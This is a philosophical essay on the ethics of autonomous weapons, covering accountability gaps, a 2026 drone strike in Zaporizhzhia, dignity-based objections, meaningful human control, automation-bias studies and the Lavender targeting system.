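**Criminal guilt** under international law requires human intent tied to a specific attack, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) explains in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by their forces that they failed to prevent, if they knew or should have known about them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies a problem with applying this rule to robots that seems more serious than Sparrow's. A robot can't form criminal intent, so there may be no crime that its commander should have known about. It may also act so fast that the commander gets no warning before the harm is done.

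Compensation doesn't require anyone to be guilty. Simpson and Müller think a company may owe money to patients harmed by its drug even if selling the drug was right. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay victims without anyone having to identify a culprit first.

**State responsibility** means that a government is accountable for what its armed forces do. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base without permission and killed Afghan civilians. The United States paid their families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. By the same reasoning, a state can compensate the victims of a robot that malfunctions. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for harm done by autonomous weapons without requiring proof of an individual's guilt.

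### The strike of 6 July 2026

A Russian drone missed its target in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The case is a useful test of responsibility because people and software each chose part of the target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks.

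This account comes from Ukrainian officers, investigators and drone experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's report doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, although reporters examined two similar drones. Nobody has publicly identified the people who launched it. The table sets out what each party could have known and done if the account is right.

| Party | Apparent intention | What they could foresee | What they could have done |
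|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose the station | To hit something there | People nearby, and a miss by an experimental drone | Chosen a military target or a test range |
| Developers of the targeting software | To make it find and strike propane tanks | The same, if they knew where it would be used | Made it call off attacks near people, or refused the work |
| Commanders who allowed the tests | To try the drones in real attacks | The same, with more evidence after each test | Stopped the tests or moved them away from the city |
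| Nvidia, which made the onboard computer | To sell a cheap general-purpose product | That some would reach Russia through resellers | Perhaps made resale harder |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and observes that the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. Perhaps nobody intended them, but an officer who shells a petrol station doesn't select a victim either, and we don't usually conclude that nobody is to blame. Unless the station had some military use, the people who sent the drone did wrong before its software chose anything. Kramer reports that, according to local air-defence officials, Russia has been aiming at civilian objects such as fuel pumps in these trials. So there is no gap in moral blame here, even though we don't know the names of the people who deserve it.

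Criminal guilt is less certain. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a war crime, so a prosecutor might not have to prove that anyone meant to kill Bubynets and the two men. The prosecutor would still have to prove who ordered the attack and what they knew about the station. Convicting someone of the killings would be harder, because the drone missed.

Russia would owe compensation for an unlawful attack by its forces, whether or not a court convicted anyone. The families may never receive it, but Russia would still be responsible even if nobody enforced payment. Nvidia seems to bear little responsibility. It told the newspaper that it doesn't sell the computer in Russia, and the same product runs many harmless machines. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants liability for companies that build these weapons, which makes more sense for whoever trained the software to recognise propane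 tanks than for Nvidia.

Investigators could also read the drone's object-recognition code and the terrain images that had guided it, which were better evidence than a pilot's memory. Defenders of autonomy can fairly say that such records might make blame easier to assign. But future drones may encrypt their data or destroy it on impact, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when drones fly without a link behind enemy lines, it can be impossible to verify what they detected. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a state could keep complete records for its own use and show its citizens none of them. Records also need to cover the people involved, since even a perfect camera log won't show who approved the mission.

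### A harder case for the law

In Zaporizhzhia, people apparently chose an unlawful target. Suppose instead that an army tests a drone thoroughly, finds that it makes fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, and sends it to destroy artillery on a front line that civilians have left. The drone bombs a surrendering gun crew. The army can compensate the crew's families, and the state remains responsible for the attack. The commander has to explain the decision to send the drone but may not deserve blame, and probably nobody is guilty of a crime.

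This gap in criminal guilt narrows if the drone does the same thing again. A commander who sends it back unchanged after the first attack can no longer claim to have had no warning that it might bomb people who were surrendering. Armies that investigate each wrongful attack and tell commanders what they find will therefore leave fewer such gaps.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. That is plausible for badly tested weapons, and legislators could make it a crime to deploy them recklessly. It is less plausible when an army has taken every reasonable precaution and its robot still does wrong.

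Human pilots also make honest mistakes for which no court would convict them. But a soldier who knowingly shoots prisoners has committed murder, whereas if a robot shoots them, there may be nobody to convict. If armies replaced such soldiers with reliable robots, fewer prisoners might die, but a larger share of the remaining deaths would go unpunished.

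## Is it wrong for a machine to decide even when it decides well?

Imagine a faultless drone that attacks only lawful targets, always detects a surrender, never causes excessive harm to civilians, and never kills without military need. It finds an enemy gunner loading shells into a howitzer and kills him. No officer made that decision, though an officer who knew all the facts would have made the same one.

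Has the drone's army wronged the gunner? Objections about errors, poor judgement and unpunished crimes no longer apply, so any objection to this drone must be one of principle. Five arguments are meant to provide one.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, accepted that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war as well as people do, or better. He still opposed using them without meaningful human control. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out the reasons. The person a machine targets becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and can't appeal to the enemy's humanity. Without human deliberation, the killing is arbitrary. And the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose some of their dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

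The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. As Sharkey reports, Asaro thinks justice requires a person to consider the evidence and other ways to interpret it, and to form an informed opinion, before anyone takes a life. A criminal trial helps show the appeal of this idea. Even if software always passed the sentence that a wise judge would, many defendants would still want a judge, because a judge can understand what ten years in prison would mean to them.

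The gunner would have no chance to plead with human enemies either. An artillery crew ten kilometres away could kill him without knowing anything about him. The crew would at least have considered whether to kill whoever was at the howitzer. But an officer, who knows what death is, also decided to send the drone to destroy guns and kill their crews. Heyns and Asaro need to explain why that earlier, more general decision isn't enough.

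Sharkey describes the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher as the main critic of the dignity argument. Birnbacher objects that people use "dignity" as another word for the whole of morality, or simply to express strong feelings. On his account, dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used purely for someone else's purposes. The gunner has little to complain of on this view, because soldiers know what war involves. Severe mental suffering can violate dignity as torture does, so civilians might have a complaint if unpredictable armed machines kept them in constant dread, although remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

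An act can be wrong because it violates human dignity, even if it would save lives. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, cites a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even if it threatens people on the ground, because this would use the passengers as a means of protecting others. That ruling limits what the state may do to the passengers, whether a pilot or a computer fires the missile. The dignity argument against autonomous weapons must instead show that an army may kill an enemy gunner but may not let a machine decide to kill him.

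Leveringhaus doubts that dignity can support the claim that it is wrong for a machine to decide. An army that kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering violates their dignity equally whether it uses bombers or robots. Soldiers have less protection than civilians, because they have no moral claim against being attacked in combat and their own states already use them as instruments.

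Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons threaten human dignity, but that other weapons do too, including any that cause extreme suffering. Ideas of dignity also vary between cultures and over time, and both sides of the debates about abortion and euthanasia appeal to dignity. Sharkey therefore advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and finds it more convincing to argue that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing. That may be good advice for a campaign, but the argument about machines' limitations doesn't apply to a faultless drone, which by assumption has none of them.

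### Thought or consciousness?

Heyns wrote that before a killing, someone must "apply his or her mind" to whether it is necessary. Haiden, an ethicist at the University of Hohenheim in Germany, imagines a machine that could do something like this. It might reason at length about how to protect human life, accept its own destruction to avoid a death, and kill only to save others. Such a machine would take more account of the value of life than an exhausted soldier might.

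If Heyns would still object, Haiden argues, the problem must be that machines aren't conscious, rather than that they don't think. A person can feel pain or hear a piece of music that brings back their teenage years, but a drone experiences nothing. A machine may give great weight to keeping a person alive, but it can't appreciate that the person has a view of their own life, because it has no such view itself. Haiden calls the issue "non-conscious on conscious violence".

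Haiden thinks consciousness also best explains why people have dignity, and borrows an example from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. A waiter's life is as full from his point of view as yours is from yours, so he is more than a background character in your day. Other explanations have awkward results. If dignity came from the ability to set goals, a machine that set goals without being conscious would have it, and a conscious being that couldn't set any would not. If it came from being human, aliens with minds as rich as ours would have none.

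Haiden clarifies the dignity argument but rejects it as it stands, because he concludes that the leading versions don't show that killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates dignity. The most promising version is that sending such machines undermines norms that matter to us, which makes this a dispute about how people should express respect for conscious life. Haiden thinks people need to settle that dispute before anyone can seriously use the dignity argument.

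This change of focus suggests that a conscious machine might satisfy the critics, but cleverer software would not. But consciousness can't be enough. A soldier who kills for pleasure is conscious and may understand exactly what he is taking from his victim. Critics presumably want the decision made by someone who takes the victim's life seriously, and human soldiers don't always do that.

### Respect between enemies

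Sparrow bases a different argument on the relation between the people who fight. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war, whatever you intentionally do to someone must be aimed at them as a person. A soldier who shoots a gunner to stop him shelling a town can meet this requirement, because the soldier is responding to what the gunner is doing, but someone who bombs the gunner's family to break his spirit does not. Sparrow suggests that when a machine chooses the target, in some sense nobody decides whether the gunner should live or die, so the relation is missing.

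Sparrow also sees that the main weakness of this argument is that it treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a moral agent, we can just as well say that the officer who launched it killed the gunner with it. The officer didn't know who would die, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. When a soldier lays a mine, nothing has yet determined who will step on it. If enemies can respect each other while using missiles and mines, it is hard to see why they couldn't while using drones.

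This comparison could count against the older weapons instead. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, and that comparing them with autonomous weapons may increase the unease. But people may dislike mines mostly because they can kill children years after a war. A faultless mine would avoid this problem. It would explode only under an enemy soldier who is taking part in an attack, and would disarm itself when the war ends. If that soldier has no special complaint about being killed this way, a weapon's inability to understand what it destroys isn't enough to make a killing disrespectful. If he does, critics of autonomous weapons should object to mines for the same reason.

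Artillery is easier to defend because its crew decides to fire shortly before the shells land. A mine can wait for months, and an autonomous drone might search for hours. Sparrow defines autonomous weapons partly by uncertainty about what they will attack and why, which remains even when they work perfectly. More is therefore undecided when they are launched than when a cruise missile is, but this is a difference of degree and doesn't mark a clear point at which respect becomes impossible.

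Sparrow replies that the more people praise a machine's complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the machine merely carries out an officer's intention, and that it might have just enough agency to break the connection between the officer and the gunner. Skerker and colleagues doubt that anything less than a full moral agent could break that connection, and a full moral agent could itself respect the gunner.

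They also interpret Nagel's principle differently, as mainly about why someone is attacked. On this reading, it is respectful to target people for something they chose to do, such as becoming soldiers, but not for their ethnic group or for being in a certain place. A faultless drone would meet this requirement better than an artillery barrage that kills everyone in a street.

### Killing for the right reasons

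Christian writers on war, including Augustine and Aquinas, cared about what soldiers intend as well as what they do. Suppose two soldiers each shoot an enemy gunner who is shelling a town. One wants to protect the town, while the other has wanted for years to kill someone of the gunner's religion. Both killings may be lawful, but many people would say the second soldier did something worse.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for reasons. As Skerker and colleagues explain, acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. A drone's programming can explain why it fired without giving the drone a reason, just as a thermostat's setting explains why the heating came on.

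Skerker and colleagues, who include Purves and Jenkins, accept that this argument "cuts both ways", because a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Even a minority might be enough. Suppose killing for a good reason is one unit better than killing for no reason, and killing for an evil reason is two units worse. Machines would then be preferable if more than a third of soldiers' killings had evil motives. Nobody has reliable figures for this, and soldiers' motives are often mixed.

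The officer who launches the drone also has reasons. If the officer wants to stop the shelling, the gunner is killed for a good reason, although it applies to gun crews in general. Commanders who order an offensive also act for general reasons. Defenders of the argument could insist that whoever selects the individual target must have the right reason, but they would need to say why.

### What soldiers owe one another

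Skerker and colleagues think the arguments from responsibility, respect and reasons all fail as they stand, but that a single idea about soldiers can repair them. It begins with the moral equality of combatants, the view that ordinary soldiers on both sides of a war may kill one another without wronging one another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who joins an army gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. A terrorist who kills a soldier still wrongs that soldier.
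2. Enemy soldiers give up the same right in return, which allows both sides to defend their countries.
3. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, who understands the value of a life and can choose not to take it.
4. A machine has no such understanding, because it has no life of its own to value.
5. An officer can't pass the permission on to a machine, just as an accountant can't send a client's private papers to another firm.
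6. Therefore an officer who sends a machine to choose targets wrongs every soldier it kills, however accurate it is.

The same reasoning rules out sending an army of trained dogs or of children. It allows a submarine officer to launch missiles, because the officer can still understand what it means to kill people far away and knows that people at home are vulnerable to attack too.

Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why many people, and especially soldiers, find killing by robots grotesque, though one of them admits to not feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. They don't claim to have proved the moral equality of combatants. Some philosophers reject that equality, and think soldiers who fight for an unjust cause gain no permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues also leave open whether the wrong they describe could be outweighed by the lives that machines might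 save.

The argument's fifth step seems the weakest. A client who hires an accountant expects the accountant to use tax software, and the accountant doesn't betray the client by letting the software process private papers. If a drone is more like tax software than like another firm, the officer hasn't passed the permission to anyone.

Skerker and colleagues consider a similar objection. According to this objection, a simple weapon isn't an agent, so the officer is the one who kills. If a weapon can follow the moral rules of war, it must be able to have duties, so soldiers could give up their right not to be killed by it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons but reply that an advanced one could obey the rules as well as soldiers do, because it makes fewer factual mistakes and reacts faster, even though it understands nothing about morality.

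That is plausible, but it has a strange result. A crude drone that compares camera images with stored examples is the officer's tool, so the enemy soldiers it kills have no special complaint. If engineers improved its judgement enough, the soldiers it killed would have one. We normally expect a more careful weapon to wrong its targets less.

The second step can also be used to defend machines. Soldiers give up their right partly because the arrangement benefits both sides. If soldiers on both sides would be safer facing machines that never shot prisoners or the wounded, they would have a similar reason to let enemy officers use such machines. They wouldn't have to give the machines themselves any permission.

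### The freedom not to kill

Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom the law allows them to kill. Robert Graves chose not to shoot a bathing soldier in the First World War, and the Predator pilot in Afghanistan refused a strike that others had judged lawful. Leveringhaus argues that when a machine replaces a person at the moment of attack, people lose the ability to revise a decision to kill.

A faultless drone might well kill the bather, because he is still an enemy soldier and could be back at his gun in an hour. This argument shows more clearly than the other four what we would lose by using a faultless machine, and people could die as a result. It also explains Heyns's complaint that nobody can appeal to a machine's humanity.

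Older weapons also limit the freedom to change one's mind, since nobody can call back a shell. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so its crew has little time to reconsider. An officer who launches a drone at noon might learn at three o'clock that a ceasefire is likely by evening and no longer want to kill anyone. Unless the officer can call the drone back, it will carry out a decision the officer no longer supports.

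Mercy can also do harm. A gunner whom a soldier spares may kill ten people in the town the next day, and the discretion that allows mercy also allows other soldiers to kill out of spite. Engineers could program a drone to spare anyone who is bathing or asleep, but this would only copy kinds of mercy that people had already thought of. The Predator pilot, by contrast, was responding to one particular man and child after watching them for weeks.

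Leveringhaus does not think the loss of human agency makes autonomous weapons morally repugnant. It seems more reasonable to treat the loss as a reason against them that other reasons can outweigh. That reason is weak when a drone attacks a howitzer that is shelling a town, and stronger when it hunts soldiers who pose little immediate danger.

### Could the people at risk prefer the machine?

A civilian would have reason to prefer a faultless drone to ordinary soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians through carelessness or anger. Soldiers might prefer it too. Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that a weapon better than people at recognising lawful targets would give soldiers more assurance that nobody would kill them after they surrendered or were badly wounded.

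Whether soldiers should prefer to face drones or people depends on how often human enemies show mercy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faultless drones would lawfully kill 100 of 1,000 soldiers. Human enemies would spare 10 of those 100 but murder 20 others after they surrendered, so 110 would die. A soldier who cared only about survival would prefer the drones. But if human enemies spared 30 and murdered 20, 90 would die, and the same soldier would prefer to face people.

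Someone could also reasonably care about more than survival. A defendant might accept a slightly higher risk of a harsh sentence to face a human judge, and a soldier might likewise accept a slightly higher risk of death to face a human enemy. But caring mostly about staying alive would be reasonable too.

As Sparrow pointed out about civilians in Pakistan, people can prefer one danger to another without consenting to it. A hostage may prefer a gentle kidnapper, but that doesn't make the kidnapping acceptable. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the preference to justify an attack, but it is less convincing when the attack is justified anyway and the only question is whether a person or a machine should choose the targets. If the gunner would rather face the machine, an army that sends soldiers instead for the sake of his dignity has to explain how ignoring his wishes respects him.

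### Does revulsion make a weapon disrespectful?

Since an officer can kill through a robot as through any other tool, Sparrow's final argument concerns what the choice of tool expresses. It runs as follows:

1. Respect for the enemy's humanity limits how soldiers may treat them, even when killing them is allowed.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respectful.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of that person's life.
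4. Therefore using autonomous weapons is disrespectful, and governments have good reason to ban them.

Sparrow's best example is the mistreatment of corpses. A dead soldier can't suffer, but mutilating the body is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, and their views can change, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much more stable. Similarly, a hand gesture is rude only because people understand it as rude, but someone who knows this and makes the gesture anyway still insults the other person.

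Sparrow concedes that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, and that it is unsettling to call something evil in itself on the basis of a convention. He replies that governments banned chemical weapons only after a period of argument, and that people now think the ban recognised something that was already true.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the second step. If chemical weapons were always wrong, shared feelings only helped people notice it, and something else must have made them wrong. Skerker and colleagues suggest it was the needless suffering that poison gas causes. A faultless drone would not cause such suffering.

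Widespread feelings can also be badly wrong. Leveringhaus warns that the "yuck" factor is unreliable, because people find harmless things disgusting and feel no disgust at some serious wrongs. Sharkey notes that for much of history people did not see slavery as an affront to dignity. If convention decided what respect requires, slavery would have been respectful for as long as most people accepted it. Sparrow can answer that convention decides only the details, but whether a machine may choose who dies seems too important to be a detail.

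Even if convention were a good basis, the argument would still require most people to feel as Sparrow says they do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides recent evidence. The polling company Ipsos ran an online survey for the paper between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement with several moral statements from 1 to 7. The midpoint of both scales is 4.

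| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 5.52 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 5.65 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 5.43 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 5.15 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.39 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.73 | 6.14 |
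| Spain | 4.87 | 5.71 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.36 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country rated the autonomous system lowest of the six uses, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Average ratings for analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes ranged from 5.04 in Finland to 5.50 in China. Italians agreed most strongly that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, but still rated the autonomous system more appropriate than Americans did.

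The wording probably explains part of this. The question described a defence system, and "enemy units" might suggest tanks more readily than people. Jungherr and colleagues think that ratings of an attacking weapon would probably have been more closely linked to people's moral objections. The moral statements all expressed opposition, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would have raised those averages. Some respondents may also believe, without contradiction, that such weapons are wrong in general but justified when a country is under attack.

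In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages probably overstate approval a little.

Moral objections lowered ratings of the autonomous system, but general attitudes to AI had a larger effect. People whose moral opposition was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six respondents, if answers follow a bell curve) rated the system about 0.17 points lower, other things being equal. People whose belief that AI would benefit society was equally far above average rated it about 0.74 points higher. If revulsion at killing by machines were as deep as Sparrow supposes, we might expect it to have a larger effect than hopes that AI will bring economic growth and better government.

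The survey supports part of Sparrow's third step, since people in all nine countries tend to agree that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. But Jungherr and colleagues didn't ask whether such weapons show disrespect for the people they kill. Someone who expects the weapons to hit the wrong people could agree with every moral statement in the survey and still not object to a drone that never made mistakes. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have experienced a recent war. To test Sparrow's claim, researchers would have to ask people whether a machine that never makes mistakes shows disrespect for an enemy soldier by killing him.

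## Does human supervision remove the moral problem?

In all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed, people tended to agree that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. But the person in control can know a lot or very little about the target. The Predator pilot in Afghanistan had watched one man for three weeks before refusing to shoot him. An officer who approves a target suggested by a computer every 20 seconds has the same formal power to refuse, but may know almost nothing about the people being targeted.

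### What "meaningful" was meant to exclude

Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group held that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack in any substantive sense. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude this kind of button-pressing.

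Article 36 left governments to define much of what "meaningful human control" means, which helped the phrase spread. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. British defence doctrine also uses it, although *Warfare* lists Britain among the countries that have not joined calls for a ban. If governments on both sides can endorse the phrase, it doesn't by itself settle which weapons are acceptable.

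Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to be more precise in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed three criteria:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

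None of Horowitz and Scharre's three criteria requires a person to approve each target at the moment of attack. They didn't want a standard so strict that it would rule out weapons armies have used for generations, such as artillery that fires at map coordinates. A crew that switches on a ship's defensive gun in empty waters could meet all three.

The criteria can also fail when a person approves every strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in its war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The officers involved may have been well trained and made a conscious decision, but they lacked accurate information about the target.

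### How a machine can be autonomous and under control

Filippo Santoni de Sio, one of Christen's co-authors, and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

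- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can trace whatever the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a howitzer, and a school bus stops beside the gun. The commander has a strong reason not to kill the children. If the drone detects the bus and turns away, its behavior has tracked that reason, even if the commander is asleep. Suppose instead that a pilot controls a drone by joystick, but the video arrives two seconds late and the missile hits the bus. A person was directly involved throughout, but the system's behavior did not track that person's reasons.

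On this account, a system's autonomy is compatible with human control and can even increase it. For example, people have better control over a missile that diverts when a civilian appears than over a shell that they cannot call back.

Tracing requires somebody who understands what the weapon will do, and this is harder to satisfy than it looks. The engineers may understand only the software and the commander only the battlefield, so an army could employ both and still have nobody who understands what the drone will do on that battlefield. The remedy is a combination of training and simpler weapons, because appointing someone as responsible doesn't give them that understanding.

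Tracking has a different problem. A government that wants to punish a village could build a drone that responds perfectly to its wishes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude this case because they require the system to respond to relevant *moral* reasons. But then people who disagree about how many civilian deaths are excessive will also disagree about whether a weapon is under control.

The account also doesn't answer Christof Heyns's objection. The faultless drone that kills an enemy gunner could meet both conditions, because it does what its commander has good reason to want and the commander understands it. Heyns wanted someone to consider whether this killing was necessary, and nobody did. "Meaningful human control" therefore covers two separate demands, that weapons reliably do what people have good reason to want and that a person consider each killing. An autonomous weapon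 might meet the first demand, but a weapon that met the second would no longer be autonomous.

### Do supervisors really decide?

A government could formally meet Heyns's demand by requiring a person to approve every attack. But that person may approve attacks without really deciding on them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had been told to trust their system.

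Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers had said the adviser was.

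Brief training, such as an hour's introduction to targeting software, might therefore make a sceptical soldier overconfident. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so trained air-defence crews might behave differently.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to the one at issue. More than 500 people saw aerial images marked as enemies or allies. They then saw an image without its mark, had to remember whether it showed an enemy or an ally, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's advice to about 50% after it.

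The task was hard to do from memory, which may have made people unusually ready to defer. Still, the result weakens the case for one popular remedy, having officers form their own opinion before they see the machine's answer, because the participants did this and changed their minds anyway.

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without planted errors. All of them were free to ignore the advice. The doctors given the planted errors scored about 73% on their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others.

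### When a supervisor adds mistakes

Supervision can also fail when a person overrules a machine that was right. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

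The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. Two of the experiments show how this works:

| Task | Errors per 100, AI alone | Errors per 100, people alone | Errors per 100, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 27 | 45 | 31 |
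| Identifying birds in photographs | 27 | 19 | 10 |

People who were good at recognising birds apparently knew when to overrule the software, but people who were bad at spotting fake reviews did not, and by intervening they added four errors per hundred reviews.

Few of the 106 experiments concerned war, and most involved short tasks with no time to learn the machine's weaknesses. If the pattern holds for weapons, a person should add most where people still judge better than machines, such as when deciding whether a bridge is worth six refugees' lives. A person may do harm where the machine is better, such as when recognising a missile. Requiring someone to approve every shot would then lead to more deaths in some settings. People who support the rule on principle can still defend it, but they should acknowledge those deaths.

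A more reliable machine may also be harder to supervise well. Suppose a targeting system makes one mistake in 1,000 suggestions, and an officer reviews 20 a day. The officer would see one mistake every 50 days on average. After weeks of correct suggestions, few people would examine the next one as carefully as the first. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves people to handle the rare cases it can't, while depriving them of the everyday practice they need to do so.

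### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that marked suspected fighters in Gaza, is the best-known case of human supervision that may have been nominal. It was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correct. The errors included people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

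Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers also said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so the army had already made much of the proportionality judgement before they reviewed a target.

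At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that each target was a man would not protect a man whom the software had confused with his cousin. If five of every 100 people listed by mistake were women, the check would remove those five and leave the other 95.

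The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

The sources were anonymous, and nobody has published records showing how long officers took. However, the military's denial is hard to reconcile with an early 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at its signals intelligence unit described software that found new Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its rules rather than what officers did in practice.

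If the officers are right, Lavender formally had people in the loop, but in practice the army let the software choose who would die. This arrangement would fail Horowitz and Scharre's second criterion, because nobody can learn enough in 20 seconds to judge whether an attack is lawful.

The need for speed doesn't seem to excuse it either. A ship's missile crew may have only seven seconds to act, but most of these men were reportedly attacked at home, often at night. At 30 minutes of serious checking per name, 100 officers could have reviewed the whole list in about 23 shifts. That would have delayed some attacks, and some of the militants would have used the time to fight. But unlike the ship's crew, the army had time for thorough checks if it accepted a lower rate of attacks.

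A defender of Lavender could fairly ask how it compares with human analysts' lists. If more than 10% of the names on those lists in earlier wars were wrong, and officers approved them just as quickly, Lavender might have made each targeting decision more reliable. It would still have made it possible to attack far more people.

### Blame for the nearest person

A supervisor who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while in an automated system the nearest person may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

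One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared shut on the control panel, where a light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Early accounts emphasised their errors more than the panel's design.

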